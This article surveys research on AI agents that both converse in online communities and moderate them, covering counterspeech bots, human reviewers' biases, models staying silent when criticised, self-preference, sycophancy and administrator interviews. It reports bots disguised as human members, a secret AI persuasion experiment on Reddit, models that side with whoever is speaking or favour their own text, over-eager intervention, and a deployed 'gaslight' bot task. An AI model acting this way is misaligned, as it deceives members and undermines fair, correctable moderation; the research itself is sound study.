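Participants rated Civilbot's replies on scales from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.33 for credibility, 3.31 for overall agreement and 2.84 for the strength of the reasons given. Wang and colleagues conclude that bystanders generally found Civilbot credible, but the credibility and agreement scores are only just above the midpoint. Participants' confidence in opposing hate speech and their willingness to do so rose only slightly. No group saw the same replies from a human, so the study cannot show how much of the reaction was due to Civilbot being a bot.

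Those who saw Civilbot as a carrier of community norms valued its detachment. One said that people usually won't argue with a robot and will accept its view of what is wrong. Others were reassured that someone, even a bot, had objected in a hostile thread. But participants who wanted a real argument found Civilbot shallow because of this detachment. They complained that it gave formulaic advice in stiff language and did not engage with the reasoning behind the hateful post. When it expressed solidarity with a group, one participant dismissed it as "just a void machine" whose support changed nothing.

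In line with these comments, replies based on reasoning scored higher than emotional ones for quality and acceptance. The effect sizes (Cohen's *f*) were 0.21 and 0.24, where 0.10 is conventionally small and 0.25 medium. The advantage in quality was larger when the tone was friendly and was not statistically significant when it was hostile. Participants' own replies to the hateful posts tended to be harsh, but several participants disliked the idea of a machine attacking a person.

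The average change in willingness to join in may have been small because participants reacted in opposite ways. A good reply from Civilbot encouraged some to speak and made others feel they no longer needed to. A poor one discouraged some but provoked others, including one who "couldn't resist correcting it". Correcting Civilbot carried no risk, but a member might hesitate to correct an agent that could ban them.

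Taking part in a community might help an agent avoid Civilbot's weaknesses, because participants wanted replies that fit the site's customs and addressed what people had argued. It might also reduce the agent's authority somewhat. Two participants thought a reply that sounded like personal expression would weaken Civilbot's standing as a symbol of community norms, and an agent that shares its opinions every day will often sound like that.

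### Telling people who will review a report

Members often do not see the enforcer, and learn at most whether a person or a program will decide. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) tested whether this information affects people who report posts. They asked 2,936 American adults to choose one of seven rule-breaking posts, such as a recommendation to drink bleach against COVID-19, and report it using one of 54 versions of a form.

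The versions differed in their menus, in how much of the site's guidelines they displayed and in whether they had a text box for comments. Some ended with only a thank-you, others with an added notice that human moderators would review the report, and others with a notice that an automated moderator would. Participants then rated the process on seven-point scales.

One question asked whether the system would review posts consistently, regardless of the age, gender or other personal characteristics of the person reporting them. The average was 5.55 among people who expected an automated moderator and 5.54 among everyone else. The second group included both people who expected a human and people who knew nothing about the reviewer, so the averages don't directly compare bots with humans. Naming the reviewer made just as little difference to whether people found the process transparent or felt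 able to express their objections.

The sample was large enough that an average difference in consistency of more than about 0.13 points is unlikely. But the result applies only to people reporting someone else's post, before anybody has made a decision. Members whose own posts have just been removed may care much more about who removed them. Participants could also easily have overlooked the information about the reviewer, and only the automated version included a justification (that automation helps to handle hundreds of millions of reports). Most importantly, the imaginary reviewer had never spoken to the participants or argued with the author of the post.

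An average can also hide strong preferences on both sides. When Shim and Jhaver asked for suggestions, 61 participants wanted a human reviewer and 24 wanted an AI. The earlier experiments they cite also had mixed results. Pan and colleagues found that people saw a panel of human experts as more legitimate than either paid reviewers or algorithms. Other experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness, transparency or trust between human and AI moderators. The kind of human may therefore matter as much as whether the moderator is a human or a program.

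Other features of the form had clearer effects. A text box raised participants' sense that they could express their objections from 4.94 to 5.67, and detailed guidelines raised perceived transparency from 5.15 to 5.44. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which public explanations for removed posts helped bystanders learn what was acceptable and made them more active. Such explanations might not work for an agent that had been arguing in the thread, because readers might see them as a continuation of the argument.

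### Human reviewers and the stronger party

A member who distrusts an agent may be able to appeal to a human, but the human may not treat the two sides equally. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp. The business usually has more expertise and knows the rules better than the customer.

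The researchers took 100 real disputes and made edited copies, most of which added a single feature to one side's statement, such as a threat or an offer of compensation. They tested ten features. Fifty participants each judged 70 disputes, choosing on a five-point scale which side to support. Half of the participants also saw advice labelled as coming from an AI.

The table shows the features that moved judgments significantly towards the business in at least one group. Each number is the average shift between the original and edited disputes, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.

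| Added feature | Shift without advice | Shift with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Link to an outside source | Not significant | 0.31 |
| Threat of punishment | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Extra length | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Several of these features helped the business even when they appeared in the customer's statement. Participants read threats from a business as official and threats from a customer as emotional. They saw an offer of compensation as sincere, but a customer's request for a discount as opportunistic. On the unedited disputes, they showed no significant preference for either side, although a preference for businesses was close to significant.

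Li and colleagues conclude that the advice eased four of the biases, made one worse and introduced another. The clearest improvement was for threats. Li and colleagues also count compensation and extra length as improvements, but the shifts in the table barely changed. References to rules became more persuasive with advice, although the reported figure of 0.52 may be too high, since the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.45. Links also began to help, even though they led nowhere. One participant trusted them, believing the AI had checked them.

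The researchers wrote the advice themselves, rather than having an AI generate it, using the votes and reasons of Dianping's crowd moderators. This kept the quality of the advice steady, but the experiment cannot show how a real model's advice would affect people. It also cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of labelling it as an AI's, because nobody saw the same advice attributed to a human. The sample was also small for a test of ten features. In the group without advice, only the results for threats and compensation would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

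Even so, the results matter for a dual-role agent, which has many of a business's advantages in a dispute with a member. It can cite a rule, mention a possible ban and defend itself at length in technical language. In the bottle dispute, the agent might send the reviewer the civility rule and several paragraphs about yeast and pressure, while the critic's message contains an insult and a claim that the figure is wrong. A human reviewer could side with the agent without noticing that it had confused gallons with litres, and advice from a second AI that cites the same rule might make that mistake more likely.

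Passing a case to a human therefore takes the decision away from an agent with an interest in the outcome, but the agent keeps its advantages in presenting its side. The comparison with restaurants may hold only in part, because a reviewer might be more suspicious of a machine. Having the reviewer check the disputed fact before reading either side's account might help, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

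### Bots disguised as members

The participants in these experiments judged other people's posts, but in field experiments researchers have rebuked people for their own posts. In *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021), Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues ran a bot for about six months in two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. When the bot detected a personal attack, it waited three to six minutes and then replied with a message assembled from ready-made phrases. The message expressed polite disapproval, appealed to general values such as respect, or reminded the attacker that the target had feelings.

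The researchers compared 454 users who received a reply with 437 users of other subreddits who did not. They measured the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply. For the comparison group, they used a random date in place of the reply date.

| Message | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
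| General values | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| The target's feelings | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Attacks fell significantly more after each of the three kinds of message than in the comparison group, and the three worked about equally well. The declines were between five and seven attacks per thousand comments, which is a small change for any one person but a respectable result for a single reply from a stranger.

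Some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The bot replied just after an attack, when users may have been angrier than usual, while the comparison dates were random. The users also came from different communities. The study included only people who commented at least as often afterwards as before, which left out anyone the rebuke silenced or drove away. It therefore cannot show whether the bot made people comment less, one of the main worries about an enforcer that is always present.

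The bot posed as a human. The researchers bought a Reddit account with a history of posts and gave it a male-sounding username. One of them posted a few comments a day from it, recommending jazz albums, discussing the habits of octopuses and helping with homework. In its slides, Samurai Labs, the company behind the bot, describes the character as a jazz fan named "James Walker". Four of the study's seven authors worked for the company, which had a commercial interest in the result.

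The account in this study was only a little like a dual-role agent. It rebuked people and also chatted about octopuses, but a human wrote the chat, and only in communities where the bot did not intervene. The people it rebuked could find this friendly history on its profile, but they had no reason to know the account as a fellow member. Because every rebuke came from the same account, the study also cannot show whether the history made any difference.

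### Counterspeech from language models

A language model can write a reply to each particular post instead of using ready-made phrases, but the results so far are mixed. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to answer Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. They randomly divided the tweets that their system detected into two groups. After human checks, they posted 753 replies and left 729 tweets unanswered for comparison. They disclosed that the account was a bot, and it took no other part in the discussions.

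The researchers measured how the audience reacted to the tweets, but did not track the later behaviour of the people who posted them. Among tweets that started a thread and received at least ten more views, likes per view were 23% lower when the bot had replied. This benefit appeared in only one of the four groups examined, with no significant change among tweets with at least a hundred more views or among tweets that were themselves replies. The bot also seems to have started arguments, since other users' replies per view were 158% higher when it had replied to thread-starting tweets with at least ten more views.

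A person approved every reply before the bot sent it. Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts, including 238 because the original tweet was not hateful. Without this review, nearly one in five of the bot's rebukes would have gone to someone whose tweet was not hateful.

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports the clearest failure. Its experiment on X (formerly Twitter) included 2,664 users who had posted hateful content in June and July 2024. The experiment randomly assigned each user to receive no reply, one of several generic messages, or a message that the language model Llama 3 had written for that post. Both kinds of message either encouraged empathy or warned of the consequences of posting hate. Over the next two weeks, the experiment measured whether users deleted the original post, how many more hateful posts they wrote and whether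 their language became less toxic.

Generic warnings reduced hate speech, but the model's tailored replies did not and may have made it worse. In a separate survey, 500 people were as likely to recognise the model's warnings as warnings as they were human-written ones, so a failure to recognise them does not seem to explain the difference. Bär and colleagues had suggested beforehand that tailored messages might be easier to identify as AI-written, and that users who noticed might resist them or feel deceived. Another possibility is that a tailored warning reads like the start of an argument rather than a rule being applied. The experiment did not test either explanation.

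Humans controlled the accounts, which had neutral names and posted about sunsets or shared items from NASA to look like ordinary users. Like James Walker, the accounts had a posting history but no relationship with the people they rebuked.

General research on counterspeech does not settle what an agent should write. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned four strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets and found that asking people to take a minority's perspective reduced hate speech. But on Reddit, polite counterspeech had little or no effect on how much people used hate forums, according to USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024). Hostile replies made people about 10% more likely to leave. Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers,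 still advised against hostility because it makes the internet nastier and could drive people to more extreme sites.

Whether these outcomes are good or bad depends on the community. Somebody leaving a hate forum after a rebuke may count as a success, but if a knowledgeable brewer leaves a brewing forum because the agent was rude, the forum loses someone who could have corrected the agent's mistakes.

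*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) cites studies that found machine-written counterspeech less persuasive than human-written counterspeech. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which unnecessary interventions made discussions more toxic. It also cites evidence that it helps to talk with offenders before threatening or punishing them. This supports giving an enforcer some ability to converse, though talking privately with someone about a rule involves much less than full membership of the group.

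### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared the same sanction from an agent that had been chatting with the group and from one that had not. Wang and colleagues suggest varying whether people believe a bot is human and whether it writes like one. That would be useful, but it would leave out the agent's history with the people it sanctions. An experiment on that history would need at least three kinds of group:

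| Group | Who chats with members | Who removes posts |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | The agent | The same agent, from the same account |
| Separate | The agent | A second AI account that never chats |
| Enforcement only | No AI | An AI account that never chats |

If members of the combined groups accepted removals more readily than members of the enforcement-only groups, the reason might simply be that a friendly bot had improved their mood. The separate groups would help to rule this out, because they also have the friendly bot but another account sanctions them. Comparing the combined and separate groups would show the effect of giving one account both roles.

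The removals also have to be comparable, so it would be better to use a rule that people often break by accident, such as a requirement to add a one-line summary to every link. A civility rule would be unsuitable because an agent that argues attracts more rude replies. A fixed program could detect the breaches, and the AI account would send the same notice in every group. This would test how members react to the agent without its judgment affecting the results.

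To test what happens when the agent is also an opponent, the researchers could have it take a position on a harmless question, such as whether beginners should buy expensive equipment. Members who disagree with the agent might resent its removals more only because they are harder to please in general. The researchers would therefore have to check whether the gap in resentment between those who disagreed and those who agreed was wider in the combined groups than in the separate ones.

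Members could rate the fairness of each removal in a private survey. The researchers could also record whether the person who posted the link corrected and reposted it, appealed, broke the rule again or stopped posting. They should count people who leave, which Bilewicz and colleagues did not do, and check whether polite disagreement falls among members the agent has never sanctioned.

The experiment would have to be fairly large because members of the same group influence each other. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from differences between groups. With 20 people per group and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The experiment would then need about 7 groups per arm to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of half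 a standard deviation between two arms. It would need about 39 per arm for a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparisons that use only sanctioned members would need more groups.

Participants should know from the start that the accounts are AI and can remove posts, since they can only form a view of an agent with both roles if they know it has them. Secrecy would make reactions more natural, but it is risky. Researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit, with invented identities that included a trauma counsellor, and Reddit responded with formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The groups would need to run for several weeks so that the novelty could wear off and the agent could build up a history in the community, which the accounts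 on Reddit and X only appeared to have.

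## Tests of how language models judge forum disputes

An agent can keep its roles as participant and moderator separate only if it judges fairly when its own posts are in dispute. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this judgment separately: how models answer criticism, when they step into a discussion, whose text they prefer and whether they side with the person talking to them. Some tests use real forum posts, while others use product descriptions or exam questions, which are a weaker guide to what a moderator would do.

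### Answering criticism or staying silent

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) tested what models do when somebody challenges a post. They used about 71,000 pairs of posts and comments disputing them, taken from nine communities on Reddit and Moltbook. The model played the post's author and could reply or stay silent. It issued no rulings and had no power over the challenger.

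One experiment compared "visible" and "hidden" challenges in nine configurations, each a model combined with a way of running it. Two ran inside agent software (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex), and the other seven received the prompts directly. The table shows how often each configuration stayed silent and whether the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

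| Configuration | Weights | Silent, visible challenge | Silent, hidden challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, as an agent | Private | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, direct | Private | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Codex, as an agent | Private | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | Private | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | Private | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, direct | Public | 23.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Public | 23.7% | 32.4% |
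| Qwen 3 8B, direct | Public | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Public | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five configurations with private weights, and none with public weights, were silent more often when the challenge was visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that private models may have learned in training to back off when a user disputes their output, but they did not test this.

The prompts varied whether the model itself could see a challenge, although the researchers describe a visible challenge as one that other commenters can see. For hidden challenges, they removed the text and told the model that somebody had replied but "you do not yet know what they wrote". The experiment shows that Claude, run as an agent, ignored about half of the criticism it could read, but it cannot show whether an agent behaves differently in front of an audience.

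The prompts were also worded differently. The visible version included a reminder that the model could choose not to respond, while the hidden version included an instruction to write a response. Another experiment used a similar prompt that showed the challenge but left out the reminder. With that prompt, gpt-oss-20B stayed silent only 1.2% of the time, but Claude's rate barely changed.

The difference between models with public weights and those with private weights is also less certain than it appears in the table. The public models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, so their small size might explain the difference. Each percentage for gpt-oss-20B comes from only about 200 responses, and each for Claude as an agent comes from 300. The researchers had decided to make headline claims only about differences of at least ten percentage points, and only three of the nine configurations showed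 one that large.

The evidence for the study's headline finding about model versions is weaker still. With its default setting, which then selected the older Opus 4.6, Claude Code stayed silent on 32% of challenges from r/buildapc, a subreddit about building computers. When the researchers specified Opus 4.7, the rate was 7%. But the 32% comes from 40 records, and the gap was close to zero in the Moltbook communities they checked. The researchers attribute about 2.5 of the 25 points to the model, 12.5 to the surrounding software and 10 to its default instructions. The evidence from OpenAI's models is better. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 points on the same challenges from all nine communities, so an operator could get a noticeably different agent after a routine update.

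Changing only the name of the community in the prompt also had a large effect. When the researchers asked how a typical user there would respond, Claude's rate of silence ranged from 42.7% when the prompt named a Moltbook community about AI to 97.7% when it named r/showerthoughts. The rate for every Reddit community was at least as high as for any Moltbook community. Actual behavior on the two sites is the reverse, as people who post on Reddit return to answer challenges far more often than Moltbook's agents do.

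Claude may therefore have misjudged what was normal in these communities. *VASTU* (2026), a benchmark of comments from 15 subreddits, also finds that models have trouble recognising what a community values. It infers those values from votes on comments posted in 2016 and 2017, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may reflect changes in taste or the effect of a comment's timing on its votes.

An agent that also moderates can avoid the problems of arguing with members by staying silent, but if the critic is right, the mistake goes uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues did not record which challenges were right, so their figures cannot show whether any model chose well.

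How often the models stayed silent depended heavily on their instructions. When told to decline every challenge, four of the six configurations tested were silent at least 99.9% of the time. Claude was silent 93.5% of the time and Llama 94.2%, although half of a small sample of Llama's apparent replies were explanations of why it was declining. When told to address every challenge, no configuration stayed silent.

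Results were less consistent when the instruction called for judgment. It told the models to answer substantive points but let them ignore challenges made in bad faith. Claude stayed silent 66.5% of the time, Codex 40.6% and Llama never. The researchers had fitted this instruction to Claude's behaviour, which may partly explain Llama's result. Even so, an instruction meant to keep an agent out of arguments about its own posts will probably fail sometimes.

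Models also differed in how long they kept arguing. Over four rounds, Claude's reply rate stayed close to 60%, while Qwen 2.5's rose from 72.5% to 99.8%. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 might rarely leave a member's reply unanswered.

### Stepping into other people's threads

An agent that takes part also has to decide when to join a discussion between other people. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, compared ten social scientists with six language models. Both groups read six-comment excerpts from sources including Wikipedia disputes, Reddit threads, radio debates and public consultations. They rated whether each excerpt called for encouragement, discouragement of bad behaviour, or no intervention.

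Most experts preferred to stay out of most discussions. The models were much more likely to step in, usually to encourage someone. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the option most models chose. The five clearest cases were calm exchanges of stories and opinions. The researchers suspect that people saw no need for a facilitator in these exchanges, while the models treated them as a chance to be positive.

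In a second test, models had to predict whether a facilitator would speak next. Most predicted interventions too rarely in the debates and other spoken discussions but too often in the Wikipedia disputes, the only data in this test with a traditional forum structure. These disputes were often becoming heated, and Tsirmpas and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models oversensitive to conflict. A much smaller classifier, trained on examples of human facilitation, was more consistent. On the Wikipedia data, it detected 72% of the facilitator's interventions, though 59% of its alerts were false. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, detected 43%, and 76% of its alerts were false.

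All six models were open and from older generations, and they had no examples to learn from. The experts saw only excerpts and often disagreed with one another, so a model that chose differently was not always wrong. If newer models step in as readily, however, a dual-role agent would soon have commented in a large share of its forum's threads, and it might often have to recuse itself from disputes there.

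### What the operator's settings change

How much an agent argues depends partly on its operator. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had default settings, and the others had a different personality file, model or set of operating rules.

Personality had the largest effect. An agent described as an explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, while one told to speak rarely averaged 9. An agent with a contrarian personality used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent. Agents with the default personality but other models used between 14 (Qwen 3.6 Plus) and 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The count is crude because it includes words such as "but" and "actually", which often don't signal disagreement.

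An operator can probably shape an agent's manner if the personality file is specific and the agent reads it every time. The files in this experiment were private and much more detailed than the Moltbook agents' public profiles, and the instruction that started each session told the agent to follow its personality. These differences may explain the earlier finding that Moltbook agents' posts barely resembled their profiles.

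The operating rules are closer to what people usually call guardrails. Two of the four agents could act freely, and the other two had to check every action for accuracy, safety and validity. All four used only 5 to 7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, so the checks do not explain why they argued less than the default agent. The instruction that started their sessions, which mentioned rules instead of personality, may have mattered more.

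Wilson and colleagues used one agent per setting, so they could not separate the effect of a setting from chance. They also did not measure enforcement. A calm personality might produce fewer arguments without making the agent fairer at judging them.

### Whose text a model prefers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It would be a serious fault in an agent that rules on disputes about its own posts, but it is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate self-preference from real differences in quality by comparing each model's scores with reference judgments. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90%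 above them.

Models' preference for model-written text in general may matter more than any preference for their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. Any extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The data were probably sufficient to detect an average extra preference of 3.4 points or more.

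The models were older, and the descriptions they chose between were sales pitches and summaries. Forum replies are usually rougher, and nobody asked the models to apply a rule. But if the same preference affects moderation, giving a dispute to another company's model would not remove it. The order of the descriptions also swayed some models heavily. Models chose the first description between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the type of text. This could affect forum disputes, because an agent's answer always comes before the objection to it in a thread.

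Labels saying who wrote a text can bias a language model's judgement even when the text does not reveal its author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rate one another's sets. Because the wording was fixed, a judge could not recognise its own writing style. Without labels, the models showed no overall self-preference after the researchers allowed for quality and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. When the researchers called a set "your own selection", it scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

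Models can also favour text that is labelled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, models chose AI-written passages about half the time without labels. They chose the same passages 37% to 41% of the time when the label correctly said AI, and 61% to 63% when it said human. A forum dispute between an agent and a person would involve both kinds of label, "your own answer" and "a human member's reply". The agent might favour either one, and neither experiment tested them against each other.

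Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. An agent could therefore be especially lenient with itself if it rules on a dispute in the same session in which it wrote the disputed answer.

Tests of how models judge forum comments often don't make the model a party to the dispute. Alipour and colleagues, for example, gave six models a Reddit comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had them predict whether moderators would approve or remove the comment.

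### Siding with the speaker

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or excuse the person it is talking to. It could lead an agent to side with whichever member complained last instead of defending its own answers.

Klem and Peters (2026) tested this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using conflicts from Am I the Asshole, a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave models each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and asked for a verdict of guilty or not guilty in the subreddit's own terms. The table shows how often a model cleared both parties to the same conflict when used through the API, the direct connection that software developers use, and through the consumer app.

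| Model | Cleared both, API | Cleared both, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Some of these double acquittals may be reasonable, because the models had no way to answer that nobody was at fault. In one example, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and a model cleared both of them. The differences between the API and the app are harder to dismiss, because both were tested on the same conflicts. An operator who tests a model in its app may learn little about how it will behave in an agent, because agents usually use the API.

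*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than a non-sycophantic one, and much less often prompted the user to consider that person's view. This test is one of the more relevant to moderation because the conflicts come from a forum and each side gives its own account. A moderator usually hears first from the person who reports a post.

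Models also yield more in conversation than when they compare two answers side by side. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) showed this with multiple-choice questions for seven of eight models, all now old. When a user challenged a correct answer with a full but mistaken argument, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong answer 23.5% of the time, compared with 13.4% when it judged both arguments together. It also corrected more of its wrong answers in conversation, 49.0% compared with 39.7%. Forum members may also try to talk an agent out of a ruling.

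### The bottle dispute under these tendencies

Suppose again that the brewing forum's agent confused gallons with litres and recommended too much sugar. Its settings would affect the dispute before anyone complained. If its personality file specifies confident explanations, the agent might write a long answer that expresses no doubt. If it encourages people as readily as the models in the facilitation study did, it may also have praised the questioner and thanked the third member in other threads.

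When the second member objects, the agent might not reply. Claude's 51.3% does not predict what would happen on a brewing forum, but an operator should expect some readable criticism to go unanswered. The questioner would then see a detailed answer and a rude objection, with no sign that the agent had reconsidered.

If the agent does reply, its readiness to yield in conversation would help here, because the critic is right. The same readiness would be dangerous if the original figure were correct and a confident member suggested a higher one, so the agent needs to check the calculation rather than defer to whoever objects.

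The third member's report describes the reply as abuse and may not mention that bottles might burst. A model that tends to side with whoever is talking to it, now the third member, could accept that description and overlook the warning. It might also misjudge what is normal on the forum, for example by expecting customer-service politeness from brewers who forgive rudeness about safety.

To decide whether the reply contains a valid correction, the agent has to weigh its own neat explanation against one blunt sentence from a human. A bias toward model-written text would favour the explanation, as would a note in the prompt saying that the agent wrote it. Ruling in the same session where it gave the answer could make the agent even more lenient toward that answer. The label "human member" might have the opposite effect. Giving the case to another model in a new session would remove the note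 and the shared history, but probably not the bias toward model-written text.

If the agent removes the reply and the critic who wrote it appeals, the agent then hears the critic's side. A model that often clears both parties might restore the reply as readily as it removed it, in which case both the report and the appeal would have succeeded without anyone checking the amount of sugar.

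## What moderators and members say they want

Some group administrators would value an AI that could take the blame for decisions, even if it judged disputes badly. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India. Because of encryption, WhatsApp can see little of what its groups discuss, so administrators enforce the rules. They are often friends, relatives or classmates of the people they moderate.

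In sessions of about an hour, the administrators had Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, draft rules for their own group. They then looked at AI enforcement in mock-up screens rather than in a real group. In the mock-ups, the chatbot read the group's messages, reported possible problems and offered to warn a rule-breaker, either privately or in front of everyone.

A few administrators of small, close-knit groups liked the idea of the AI delivering warnings. They expected confronting a close friend to be awkward, and they worried that an elderly relative would feel disrespected if they did the correcting. The AI could play the "bad cop" while they stayed on good terms with everyone. A woman who ran a large group of computer science students, most of them men, also liked the idea. Some of the men posted adult jokes against the rules, and she thought they might harass her if she messaged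 them herself.

This lets the administrator stay friends with members while a program enforces the rules, much as some Twitch moderators volunteer to be the "bad guy" so that the streamer can stay likeable. The arrangement works best if nobody minds disliking the AI. An agent that also talks with members as a participant needs their goodwill, so it would be a worse scapegoat.

In the mock-up, the AI reported a breach to the administrator and asked what to do, so the administrator would still have made the decision. A friend who realized this might resent the warning more than if the administrator had given it in person. Nayak and colleagues interviewed one administrator per group and no ordinary members, so they could not ask the people who would have received the warnings.

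Other administrators of close-knit groups thought AI rules and warnings would be disruptive. One said having the AI message a friend would be "AI censorship". Another expected his friends to mock him for posting written rules at all. A third deleted a suggested rule that members of his family should support each other "through thick and thin". In formal groups, some administrators thought an AI's warning would sound too bland for anyone to take seriously.

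Administrators of large, busy groups were more interested in having the AI watch the chat and summarise problems. But many felt they had no right to let it read members' messages without consent. An agent that takes part in a group raises the same concern, because it has to read the conversation to follow it.

### Operators who want a person to decide

Mastodon and similar networks consist of independent servers, whose volunteer operators set and enforce the rules. For *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of these operators, nine of them from servers for LGBTQ+ people. The operators discussed possible moderation tools and two hypothetical situations. In one, an AI removed a post by a long-standing member after several minor breaches.

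Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators want AI as a "co-pilot" and never as an "autopilot". One operator wanted every decision to go through a person, "even the most obvious things", because nobody can hold a computer responsible. Another would let a system delete only posts that the operator could restore. Several said they would take the blame for an AI's mistakes.

Some individual answers were less strict than that conclusion. A UK-based operator saw no way to moderate the network effectively without AI. Many operators made an exception for images of child sexual abuse, and one already used a tool that deleted suspected images before anybody saw them. Another wanted automatic removal of spam accounts that showed several warning signs, and another supported automatic action against clear threats and racial slurs. In all these exceptions the offence is obvious or delay is dangerous,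 and none of them resembles an argument between a member and the AI.

One operator would start with an AI that never acted automatically, and another wanted to see a track record first. Communities promote trusted members to moderator in a similar way. But these operators meant a record of accurate flags, which an agent could lack even if it were excellent company in the chat.

Several operators also wanted members to have a say before any AI joined, through a vote, advance notice or the choice to opt in. Opting in works for conversation, since members who dislike talking to the agent can leave it switched off, but not for enforcement, because a persistent rule-breaker could decline to be moderated. The operator of an agent that does both might therefore need each member's consent for conversation and the community's collective consent for enforcement.

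### Communities that design their own bot

In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) let people build a tool and see how it behaved, rather than discuss an imaginary one and guess. Botender is a system for Discord servers in which members propose tasks for a shared bot in plain English. Each task has a trigger, such as somebody saying they are bored, and an action, such as replying with a trivia question.

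A language model checks the proposal for wording that is vague, too narrow or likely to harm the community, then writes short test cases that show the problem. Members see how the bot would reply in each case, vote on the replies, edit the instructions and decide together whether to turn the task on.

The researchers first showed test cases to 90 people with experience of online groups. Most thought Botender's cases revealed more ways to improve the bot than ordinary test cases did. One participant worried that the bot's replies would leave members feeling "unimportant, unheard, and excluded". Another thought a bot seemed arrogant when it questioned someone too directly.

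31 people from six Discord communities used Botender for five days and switched on 69 tasks. Many tasks had the bot make jokes, greet members or answer common questions, but several had it reprimand members. Those bots had a weak form of the dual role, since they could not delete messages or ban anyone.

In one gaming community, the bot wished people good morning, replied "GNARLY!" to anyone who posted a single noun, and reminded members who insulted each other to be kind. It also had instructions to be "overly hostile" to anyone who was too positive, so it could have been hostile to one member and then reminded another to be kind. Participants asked for test cases that would show when two tasks conflicted, which Botender did not provide.

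Another group told its bot to respond to angry messages like an old-time cowboy calming a horse, and to scold anyone who used words such as "clanker", an insult for robots. With that second instruction, presumably a joke, the group decided that a ban on insults should protect the bot too.

Arguing over test cases did not always keep a group from deploying a bad task. One group of friends proposed a task called "gaslight", in which the bot would deny facts and dismiss people's feelings. According to a participant, the group became hesitant after seeing the bot's replies. Kuo and colleagues present this as an example of test cases turning people against a task, but they also list "gaslight" among the deployed tasks.

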